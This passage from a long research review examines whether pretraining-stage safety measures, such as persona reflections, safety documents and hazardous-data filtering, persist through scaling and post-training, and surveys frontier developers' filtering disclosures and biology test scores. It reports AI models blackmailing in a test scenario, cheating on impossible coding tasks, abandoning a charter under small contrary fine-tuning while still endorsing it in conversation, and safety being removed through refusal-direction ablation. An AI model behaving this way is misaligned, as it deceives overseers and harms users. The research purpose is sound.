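In models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with light post-training, training on text that shows harm being handled well made behaviour safer, and much of the improvement remained after further training on harmless data. A base model's score was a poor predictor of which improvements would last. Among models trained on documents about well-behaved AI, those given the documents late scored best before post-training, but the one given them throughout scored best afterwards. In the timing study, with ordinary sampling, the best point to start the intervention was between 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining for the base model, but about 20% after mathematics fine-tuning.

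Earlier text did not always last longer. Documents placed in the final billion tokens kept their effect better through post-training than the same amount spread over midtraining, and almost as well as eleven times that amount spread over the whole run. They made up half of the text in the final billion tokens but only 1% when spread over midtraining, so concentration may matter as well as timing. Other studies also differ on timing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that starting early helped, while DETER's suppression steps, which act on knowledge, resisted fine-tuning best when they began late.

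The results conflict most on whether removing text from the training data helps. Removing text about AI lowered misalignment from 45% to 31%, but removing harmful text made models less safe in both *Safety Pretraining* and the timing study. Differences between the tests may explain this. A model facing a harmful request has to recognise the harm without help, whereas Tice and colleagues' questions set a good and a bad action side by side. Removal also added little once the good documents were present. After post-training, the model with both changes picked the misaligned action 11% of the time, compared with 12% for the model with only the good documents.

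The effect of bad text seems to depend on when the model sees it. Spreading documents about badly behaved AI over the whole run gave the post-trained model a misalignment rate of 27%, against 41% for the unmodified model. Tice and colleagues note that this resembles the 4chan experiment, where toxic text made toxicity easier to remove. But adding a smaller amount of the same kind of document late in the run gave a misalignment rate of 47% or 48%. The 4chan experiment varied only the amount of toxic text, not its timing, so a developer who relied on it and let toxic text into midtraining could get the opposite result.

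## Whether behavioural effects survive longer pretraining and heavier post-training

A longer pretraining run dilutes safety text, and heavier post-training gives a model more practice at unrelated tasks. Either could weaken an effect that looked large in a small experiment. The evidence for values differs from the evidence for refusals, which seem easy to add late in training and easy to lose.

### Reflections from the first token

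*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, starts from the idea that a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer during pretraining, and that post-training then builds an assistant from them. The researchers wanted one of those writers to have the assistant's intended values from the start.

They ran the harm classifier from *Safety Pretraining* over their corpus and picked every document that scored 3 or more out of 5, plus an equal amount of harmless text. At a random point in each document, they inserted a special marker followed by a first-person comment. An open-weight Qwen model wrote these comments, which averaged 53 tokens. Each comment judged the text before it against a constitution (a written list of values and rules) and cited the relevant articles. The model being trained couldn't use the comment to predict the rest of the document, so it learned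 the original text as if the comment weren't there.

They compared a model trained this way with one that got the reflections only in midtraining, one that got them at both stages, and two that got none. One of the last two also didn't learn from the harmful documents. The early and late versions learned from the same tokens, so only the timing differed.

One test asked which of four actions complied with the constitution. Another posed dilemmas that the training text did not target, such as whether to report that results in a trial of a life-saving drug were fabricated or hide this so patients could keep getting the drug. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. A third set of tests measured resistance to eight kinds of jailbreak, which are attempts to talk or trick a model into giving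 a harmful answer.

At 3 billion parameters, the models with early reflections followed the constitution best and chose the risky option less often. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in their choices, while the other models' choices favoured learning and creativity. The table gives the advantage of starting early in percentage points.

| Test | Compared with | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
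|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Reflections in midtraining only | about 4 | 19 |
| Dilemmas | No reflections | about 2 | 18 |
| Hard constitution questions | Reflections in midtraining only | about 7 | 14 |

The early version's advantage over the midtraining version stayed about the same on the full set of constitution questions. On jailbreaks, the midtraining version matched or slightly beat the early one in both settings. A developer who cares only about jailbreaks could therefore wait until midtraining, which takes much less compute to repeat if something goes wrong.

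### Why two settings are not a scaling law

Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage of starting early grows with the pretraining budget. The advantage was greater in the model trained on more tokens, but that model also had more parameters, a different architecture and more reflections (51 million, up from about 10 million). The researchers acknowledge that their results come from one random seed.

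Even if only the budget had changed, two runs would be too few to establish how the effect changes with computation or where it levels off. The larger run used about 9 times as much computation. If every further 9-fold increase added another 15 points on the dilemmas, a model trained with as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B would show an advantage of about 76 points. A model that picks at random between two options takes the risky one half the time, so a gap that large would require the late version to be strongly inclined to misbehave. The advantage therefore has to stop growing at this rate at some budget.

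The small models may also have been too weak for the test. At 1.7 billion parameters, all the versions did about equally well on the dilemmas, perhaps because none could apply a general principle to an unfamiliar case. If so, the jump in the advantage from 4 points to 19 would mark the size at which a model becomes able to use its values, and the advantage might grow little beyond that size. This would still be encouraging, because it would mean that a small experiment can miss a benefit that a larger model would show.

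### Diluting a fixed set of safety text

The table shows how small a share of two frontier-sized token budgets the reflections from the larger setting would make up, and how many reflections a developer would need to keep the share constant. The last column scales up the 13,000 GPU-hours that the researchers spent generating the reflections.

| Token budget | Share if the set stays fixed | Tokens needed for a constant share | Computing time to write them |
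|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 0.55% | 2.7 billion | 13,000 GPU-hours |
| 15.6 trillion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.018% | 86 billion | 410,000 GPU-hours |
| 36 trillion (Qwen3-8B) | 0.008% | 198 billion | 940,000 GPU-hours |

This extra compute is proportionally largest for small models with long training runs. The reflections would add less than 2% to the roughly 26 million chip-hours of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, but nearly 80% to the 1.2 million that Qwen3-8B would take at the same efficiency. Both percentages are probably too high, because Minder and colleagues think only web text needs reflections, and frontier corpora contain a lot of code and mathematics.

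Whether a developer needs the extra text depends on what ordinary text does to the tendency between one safety document and the next. Let x be the strength of the tendency and s the share of safety text. For each token of training,

change in x = a × s − b × x

Here a is how much a safety token strengthens the tendency, and b is how fast ordinary text weakens it. If b is zero, x reaches a × s × D after D tokens, so it depends only on the number of safety tokens, s × D. If b is above zero, x settles at a × s / b in a long enough run, and the share of safety tokens, s, matters rather than their number.

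A small experiment might not reveal which case applies. Suppose, hypothetically, that ordinary text halves the tendency every 10 trillion tokens. A model that saw the reflections spread evenly over 500 billion tokens would keep 98% of their effect, but only 37% if the same reflections were spread evenly over 36 trillion.

Earlier results are mixed on whether a fixed number of documents keeps its effect in a longer run. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, determined whether a trigger phrase worked, but ordinary text never contradicts such a phrase. In Wei and colleagues' memorisation experiments, the same number of copies had a weaker effect in a longer run. Behavioural effects are probably closer to the second case, since web text contains many examples of people and fictional machines behaving badly.

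The persona experiments can't settle the matter, because the share of reflections was nearly the same in both settings. They do show that concentration isn't the only factor. The midtraining version put the same reflections into the last tenth of the run, making them about ten times as concentrated, and still did worse on the dilemmas. The variety of documents carrying reflections also seems to matter. In an experiment at the smaller size, putting reflections only on harmful documents, or only on harmless ones, weakened both constitution-following and jailbreak resistance.

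For values, then, the proportion of safety text is more likely to matter than the number of safety documents, but the proportion should probably be measured against text that teaches something contradictory, rather than against the whole corpus. If a developer lengthens a run with code and mathematics, the contradictory text may hardly grow, and a fixed set of safety documents could hold up well. If the extra tokens are web pages and novels, the developer would be wise to add safety text in proportion. For jailbreaks, a developer can avoid most of the dilution by putting the safety text in midtraining.

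### Models that drift back towards their pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and compare it to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the stiff springs stretch less than the weak ones. In the analogy, each set of training data is a spring, and its stiffness is its size:

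F ∝ |Dᵢ| × Δᵢ

|Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and Δᵢ is how far further training moves the model's predictions away from that dataset. The force F is the same for every dataset, so the smallest one loses the most. With 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 300 million of safety fine-tuning, a small disturbance would damage the fit to the safety data about 1,700 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. With 36 trillion tokens of pretraining, the ratio would be 120,000.

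Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they became unsafe faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pretraining behaviour. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and in later checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

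If the elasticity theory is right, it supports putting safety text into pretraining, because a model that drifts back towards its pretraining data would drift towards that text. Tice and colleagues cite elasticity as a reason for their experiments. But if the 2.7 billion tokens of reflections count as a separate dataset, the theory predicts that the other 36 trillion tokens would outweigh them, just as pretraining data outweighs fine-tuning data.

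The theory also ignores the order of training data, because it treats the model as an ideal compressor of all its data at once. This implies that a document has the same influence at the beginning of training as at the end. The persona experiments contradict this, since moving the same reflections to a different point in training changed the result. Ji and colleagues say that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically across pretraining and alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends their framework to individual training examples but doesn't provide that systematic test.

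### Longer training and more fragile models

Other work suggests that long pretraining makes what a model has learned easier to disturb. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on standard tests than the one from 2.3 trillion, and only about as well as the one from 1.5 trillion. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

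They explain it by what they call progressive sensitivity. They trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. In a simplified network that learns its strongest features first, they derive a condition for when further training backfires. Learning the nth feature makes the disturbed network worse once

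σₙ < 2dγ²

where σₙ is the strength of the feature, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Late in training only weak features remain to be learned, and each gives the noise something new to damage.

Overtraining may matter more for small, heavily trained models than for the largest ones. OLMo-1B showed the effect beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter version didn't show it up to 3 trillion, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, far below both figures, and Qwen3-8B on 4,500, above both. Nobody has shown that this ratio sets the threshold, however. Springer and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate in fine-tuning can sometimes avoid the damage.

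In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute much of catastrophic overtraining to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate steady for most of the run, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall and then rose sharply, as did the amount the model forgot in fine-tuning. They caution that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

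Token count probably still contributes to fragility. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of their small models, and those trained for longer were still more sensitive. This doesn't completely separate the effect of token count from that of the learning rate, because a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at a low rate. To the extent that Rofin and colleagues are right, small experiments are more informative than they look. Minder and colleagues also lowered the rate to zero, so their models already had some of the fragility that a frontier model would have.

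Neither group measured safety. If their results carry over to safety, post-training on unrelated tasks would erase more of a safety tendency in a heavily trained model than in a lightly trained one, and an attacker might need fewer examples to change the model's behaviour. A developer who does safety training last could also benefit, because that training would change the model more easily too.

Ji and colleagues found that later TinyLlama checkpoints change faster under unsafe fine-tuning. This might be partly because those checkpoints are more sensitive to any fine-tuning, rather than because they tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. If models are elastic, a longer pretraining run should make the effect of safety text harder to remove, provided that the text is a large enough part of the corpus, but if they become fragile, a longer run should make the effect easier to remove. An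 experiment could distinguish elasticity from fragility by pretraining models of one size on different token budgets with the same share of safety text, then fine-tuning each on the same unrelated data.

### Matching data and a little replay

The gains from early reflections depended on the answers used in post-training. In their standard post-training, Minder and colleagues used answers written by the same model that wrote the reflections, in the same voice and with the same constitution. When they kept the questions but used the original answers from public datasets, most of the extra benefit of starting reflections early disappeared on the dilemmas. Results on the constitution questions and jailbreaks depended much less on whether the answers matched the reflections. The researchers call the missing step persona binding, meaning that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character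 that pretraining created.

Some of that character carried over without direct prompting. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. On questions that called for that article, the model with early reflections still cited it 21% as often as after full post-training, averaged over five articles, while a model without reflections never cited it.

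The models with early reflections kept their lead on values at every tested share of safety examples in post-training, from 0% to 60%. Jailbreak resistance improved sharply with the first few safety examples and only slightly beyond a 5% share.

To test persistence, they trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Values weakened in every model but stayed stronger in the models with early reflections. The success rate of undisguised harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples, 5% as many as the chemistry examples, brought the rate back to about 2% in all the models and largely restored their values.

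Replaying safety examples during fine-tuning takes little compute and works even without safety text in pretraining, which helps a company that controls its own training. It doesn't help when someone else fine-tunes an open-weight model and leaves those examples out. A more deliberate attack, removing the internal direction that models use for refusing, had a similar effect. It broke down jailbreak resistance in every model, and those trained on reflections lost the most. The models with early reflections still made the best choices in the dilemmas.

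### Heavy reinforcement learning

These models all had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. Minder and colleagues point out that some companies already use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and say they don't know whether persona binding would survive that much reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, comes closest to a test at that scale. The researchers started with a model that had finished standard pretraining and was the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and gave a third no extra training at this stage. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics, coding and similar problems, first by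 supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the result.

On questions like those the documents were based on, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the untouched model. Average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tasks, such as writing code for an impossible problem that the model could pass only by cheating. Outside the first set of questions, additional reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did.

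The effect persisted through reinforcement learning where the test resembled the documents. The larger problem was that it hardly spread to other situations. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent in the model, regardless of how the stories ended. The experiment also added the text late, when the persona results suggest it has the least effect on values. OpenAI says the effect might last better if the text were added earlier.

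Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report more durable gains at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained base models on documents about the constitution that describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although no story was specifically about blackmail. In a small Haiku-class model, the improvements from constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

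That reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, however, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. This difference may explain much of the disagreement. Frontier developers use both kinds of training. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used their methods on every production Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale.

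Very little contrary training can undo the effect of text added in midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied models that assigned crews to trading runs in an invented world. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning assignments with ones that favoured saving money, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

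The ratio is less lopsided than it looks, because the other 8,028 examples gave no evidence about which motive was right, and all the examples that did favoured money. But real post-training data probably contains many such accidental hints, since rewards for finishing a task can favour cutting corners. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change. Across midtraining doses of up to 1 billion tokens, the mix of fine-tuning examples mattered more than the amount of midtraining text.

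Baines and colleagues also replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in a 26-billion-parameter model. The rewarded answers were again consistent with both motives. With supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents had raised charter-following by 34 points over a control model, but with reinforcement learning the gain was only 8 points. When allowed to reason before answering, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. Most of these results come from one training run each in a simple setting, and all concern text added after ordinary pretraining.

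Reinforcement learning can also make good behaviour more durable. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, then fine-tuned it on harmful examples. Averaged over three broad alignment tests, its score fell by 0.26 less than that of the model before reinforcement learning. This comparison did not include a model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the content of the rewards may matter less than the amount of training. If large amounts of reinforcement learning entrench whatever behaviour a model has by then, the effects of safety text from pretraining would mainly need to survive the early part of reinforcement learning.

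## What frontier developers have disclosed about filtering at full scale

Published descriptions of frontier training data tend to be a paragraph long and to omit how much text the filter removed and how much hazardous text got through. A developer could report the first figure and estimate the second without training an unfiltered model for comparison. If a company that trains on trillions of tokens did train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, it could learn more about filtering at scale than outsiders can from all the small experiments. The closest thing to such a comparison in a very large model concerns hacking, and its developer seems to have filtered only the later stages of training.

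### What the model documents contain

OpenAI has been relatively explicit about its filtering. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models trained on trillions of tokens. According to the model card (a document that describes a model and its tests), quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI removed harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model.

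OpenAI has used a pretraining data filter on at least two generations of models. Its statement does not include the amount of text removed, the filter's recall, or a comparison with an unfiltered model. A reused filter that did well on GPT-4o's data might do worse on a later corpus with a different mix of papers, web pages and model-written text.

OpenAI's results may also have been less encouraging than those of the open experiments. After Anthropic published its 2025 filtering experiment, O'Brien wrote that the positive results from Anthropic and his own team were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative ones. He called for more public and fully transparent research.

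Anthropic describes its training data in more general terms. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", such as deduplication and classification. A classifier might sort pages by quality, language or danger, so this description neither confirms nor refutes a claim in an online discussion that Anthropic filtered weapons-related text out of Opus 4's data to keep the model below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards.

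Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 standard and Sonnet 4 under the ordinary one. If the claim is true, the filter did not make Anthropic confident enough to treat Opus 4 as a lower-risk model. That would be evidence about how much Opus 4 knows, but not about how much more an unfiltered version would have known. The same description of the training data covers both models, so it does not explain why Anthropic released them under different standards.

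Anthropic again mentions cleaning and filtering methods for the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5. It adds that the training data includes synthetic text generated by other models, which could reintroduce material that filtering removed.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) mentions no filter for hazardous text. The company describes pretraining on public, third-party and internally generated data, then midtraining to improve specific knowledge and capabilities. After the model matched or beat human baselines on several biology tests, xAI added a filter on users' requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. It can do this because it runs the model on its own servers.

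A developer that releases its weights has fewer other safeguards to rely on. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active for each token, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining used 43 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues did, and nearly 150 times as much computation. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and personal data. It says it will add detection for specific harms in future models, which suggests that Beam had no filter for weapons-related text.

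Reflection judged the release by marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that already posed by comparable open-weight models. Under this standard, a developer has little reason to filter. If similar unfiltered models are already available, another one adds little risk, and filtering would mainly reduce some of the model's scientific ability.

A researcher told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter but hide the details of their pretraining for competitive and copyright reasons. Copyright concerns would make recall figures especially awkward to publish, since a careful account of what a filter removed would also show what the company had collected.

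### Moonshot's comparison on hacking

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026 and promised to release the weights. According to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

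The score fell by about a tenth, but if the score is the share of tasks solved, the share failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. When an unfiltered model already solves nearly every task in a test, the test can't measure the model's ability beyond its hardest tasks, so it may miss part of what a filter removes.

K3.1 Pro also outperformed its predecessor on the test, so Moonshot's data removal lowered hacking ability only relative to what it would have been without the removal. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model can meet that aim while being very good at hacking. O'Brien considers the results "pretty weak" and regrets that news headlines left out this nuance.

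The comparison provides little direct evidence about pretraining. The removed material came from midtraining and reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as a successor to Kimi K3, post-trained from the same 2.8-trillion-parameter base. The new model therefore probably kept whatever that base had learned about hacking from ordinary web text.

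Given Rathi and Radford's results on late filtering, Moonshot might have seen a larger drop if it had filtered from the beginning. But Moonshot also removed reinforcement learning tasks about software vulnerabilities, which train a model directly to find and exploit them. Removing those tasks may account for most of the 9.5-point drop, in which case the result is weak evidence about the effect of filtering text at any stage.

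Hacking is also hard to filter because so much of it is programming. A coding agent can also try an attack on a test system, see that it fails and try another, so it can work out some of what a filter removed. Feedback is slower in biology, so the drop might be larger there.

### Why Anthropic relied on classifiers instead

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, has explained on X why the company did not rely on filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. (He is not the Wei of the *Hubble* memorisation experiments.) He said that when Anthropic looked into the approach, removing only information directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do in those areas. He does see the appeal of a model that doesn't know dangerous things, since nobody could extract them by jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights.

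Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thinks more research could have improved them, but that making a model truly unhelpful for misuse would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. The model would then have been much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth the lost benefit to medicine and other life sciences.

He also expects filtering to become less useful as models do their own research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic tried filtering that kind of data as well and found it did not provide enough assurance.

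Anthropic relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, which it describes as separate models that monitor a conversation in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. It trained them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless requests and answers. Part of Wei's argument for them is that the company can update a classifier quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak, whereas changing what a model knows could require another pretraining run.

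A toy calculation shows why a company with good classifiers might see little point in filtering. Let q be the chance that a dangerous request gets past the classifiers, and u the amount of help the model gives when one does:

expected help per request = q × u

Suppose a filter cuts u by a third. With no classifiers, q is 1, so the filter lowers the expected help by a third. If classifiers already stop 99% of dangerous requests, the filter lowers the expected help only from 1% to 0.67% of what it would be with neither safeguard. Scientists who lose a good biology assistant are equally worse off in both cases. But q is 1 again for someone who steals the weights or downloads open ones, because no classifier screens their requests. One company could therefore reasonably reject filtering for a model it hosts, and another could adopt it for an open-weight model, even if they agreed on every measurement.

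Wei limits the argument to chemistry and biology. The trade-off could be different for subjects with few legitimate uses. His example is papers on AI control (the study of how to keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage), which few users would miss if they were filtered out.

The finding that narrow filters have small effects may not conflict with what Anthropic published in 2025. Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction, but this was a drop of only 2.9 points, which many people would call small. Wei's account also does not show that filtering weakens with scale, because he does not give the models' sizes or token budgets. The larger models may have inferred the missing facts from ordinary science, as the theory of a reversal at scale predicts. But Anthropic may have used a harder test or a filter with low recall, either of which could produce a small effect in a model of any size.

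### O'Brien's reply and the proposal for two models

O'Brien welcomed Wei's account of Anthropic's experience in a 2026 reply, but said researchers needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction. He asked how much knowledge of related subjects the models lost for each reduction in dangerous capability, compared with an unfiltered baseline. He also asked whether Anthropic used a simple word list or a filter with several stages, and whether its tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts. Wei had not made clear whether Anthropic ran all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

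Some of O'Brien's questions were about recovering the harmless knowledge lost through filtering. A developer can replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or give the finished model extra training on safe biology. His own team prevented most of the loss by replacing the flagged documents with general biology text. If Anthropic deleted text without replacing it, its broad filters may have appeared to reduce scientific knowledge more than necessary.

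The disagreement is largely about how precisely a filter can separate dangerous biology from the rest. O'Brien conceded that a naive filter would struggle, but said his team's 7-billion-parameter model suggested that a better one could be fairly precise. However, a model of that size has little knowledge of advanced biology even without filtering. The scientists Wei has in mind need expert-level help, and a filter might keep everything covered in an undergraduate exam while removing much of what a virologist would ask about.

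Filtering needs an agreed definition of what to exclude. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has built a test called BioTIER to inform decisions about which data to exclude and which requests to refuse. Its experts wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into those a model should answer and those it shouldn't. However, the test scores refusals, and a model can refuse a question even when it knows the answer.

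O'Brien also proposed that a developer could avoid the trade-off by pretraining and midtraining one model on filtered data, then making two copies. The first copy would get ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users. Its knowledge would reach perhaps the level of a first-year PhD student. The second would continue pretraining on the removed text and other sensitive material before post-training, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it.

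Filtered knowledge is easy to restore, which is a weakness in open-weight models but an advantage here. The largest filtered protein model matched its unfiltered counterpart after further training that took less than half a percent of the original computation. If language models behave similarly, the second copy would require little additional computation. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. O'Brien's proposal would address that limitation, as would GRAM's removable modules, which Anthropic has not used in any Claude model.

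The proposal would still leave the company with a model that contains the information the filter removed. That model would need strong protection against theft, and someone would have to decide who counts as a legitimate biologist. The proposal also doesn't address the possibility that a general model with web search could find the removed information online.

### When a model can look things up

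Wei's point about tools would apply even to a perfect filter. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a sensitive abstract when it was placed in the prompt, and a model with a search engine can find the paper on its own.

To prevent this, a developer needs a model that declines to use what it finds, or a monitor that stops it. Filtering still helps when these safeguards fail, because it limits what the model can say without looking anything up. Critics can argue that working safeguards make filtering unnecessary, but that argument is strong only if the safeguards rarely fail.

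Filtering could also make a model easier to monitor, because the model would have to search for information it would otherwise have memorized. When the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can inspect the search terms and retrieved pages, whereas a model that answers from memory leaves only the request, the reasoning and the answer to check. Open weights remove this advantage, since an attacker can connect the model to any search tool and run it without monitoring.

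Background knowledge also helps a model search well. When SecureBio's experts questioned two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the models avoided giving explicit laboratory protocols but supplied search terms for finding them and pointed to relevant databases. A model that wasn't trained on the literature might be unable to suggest the right terms. A person or an agent could make up for this by reading a few review articles first, so the missing knowledge would probably mainly slow the search, and the delay should shrink as agents get better at long research tasks.

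Users can also supply the missing information. One early version refused to write out exact genetic sequences but gave specific suggestions when the experts put sequences into the prompt. Filtering the training data could at most have removed some of the knowledge that made the suggestions good, and much of that knowledge comes from ordinary molecular biology.

By autumn 2026, O'Brien had moved closer to Wei on this point. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to keep working as models become more capable. In his view, a robust safeguard for open-weight models would have to stop them both from learning dangerous knowledge and from reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt. He thinks this needs new science more than larger versions of known methods, and he urges open-weight developers to invest in it immediately.

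### High biology scores without an unfiltered twin

Recent models do very well on tests of practical biology. The next table covers three tests written by SecureBio's specialists. The first covers laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the second routine molecular biology, and the third advanced problems that only a handful of experts can solve. Reflection ran them on Beam and 12 other open-weight models. SecureBio ran them in April 2026 on the later of the two early GPT-5.5 versions, with OpenAI's separate biological content filter switched off. According to SecureBio, a score at the expert reference is better than the typical score of the biologists who took the test.

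| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 open-weight models | Early GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% | 64.7% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| World-class biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 53.2% |

The two organisations ran the tests separately and on different dates, so small differences between the last column and the others mean little. All 13 open-weight models beat the expert reference on human pathogens, with a lowest score of 48.3%. They included the larger gpt-oss model, whose pretraining data OpenAI had filtered to remove hazardous biology.

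The published score doesn't show whether the filter failed, because an unfiltered gpt-oss might have scored 75% or the same as the filtered one. Beam seems to have had no comparable filter and scored highest, but comparing it with gpt-oss doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Beam has about four times as many parameters, it came out a year later, and its developer used different data and post-training. Any of these could explain a difference of several points.

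A filter can even work well and leave a high score. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 scored 91% on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25% and xAI's human baseline is 61%. Suppose that a developer filtered a model of this ability and the filter removed 42% of its lead over guessing, as the Weak Filter of O'Brien and colleagues did in their much smaller model. The filtered model would score

25 + 0.58 × (91 − 25) ≈ 63%

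The filter would have lowered the score by 28 points, more than twice the drop in the small experiment, and the model would still be above the human baseline. An outsider who didn't know that an otherwise identical unfiltered model scored 91% couldn't tell how much the filter had lowered the score.

The tests also cover different material from the text a narrow filter targets. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test deliberately excludes overtly hazardous material and concentrates on laboratory methods with both good and bad uses. The early GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken it. A filter that removed weapons-related papers but kept legitimate virology would probably leave this score nearly unchanged, so the high score is consistent with either a precise filter or a failed one.

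Practical tasks have the same limitation. Reflection tested the 13 models on a task in which an agent uses programming tools to plan pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join together. Eleven models solved all ten problems at least once. Biologists routinely do this kind of planning for harmless purposes, and it uses ordinary molecular biology and programming skills, which every published filter is designed to preserve.

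A low score can reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. In SecureBio's comparison, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on human pathogens but did better than the early GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have made Opus 4 look ignorant, and an evaluator might have credited data filtering. The questions it answered may have been easier or less sensitive, so this result doesn't establish how much it knew about the rest. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the model lacked practical knowledge of biology, whether or not Anthropic filtered its data.

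High scores are better evidence of how capable a filtered model is than of how much the filter removed. If a filtered model beats most specialists at troubleshooting work with dangerous pathogens, a government has good reason not to treat the filter as sufficient protection, however much it removed. gpt-oss is the clearest case because OpenAI disclosed the filter and Reflection published the test. Part of the model's score may come from reasoning at length about ordinary biology, but that ability would help an attacker just as much as remembered facts would.

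## How far small training runs can predict large ones, and what a direct test would take

No frontier developer has published a matched pair of models trained on trillions of tokens, so estimating a safety intervention's effect at that scale means extrapolating from small runs. Developers do the same when choosing ordinary training data. They can't afford to train a full-sized model on every candidate corpus, so they train small ones and hope the results carry over. Researchers have tested how often the corpus that works best for small models also works best for large ones.

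### How often small runs pick the right corpus

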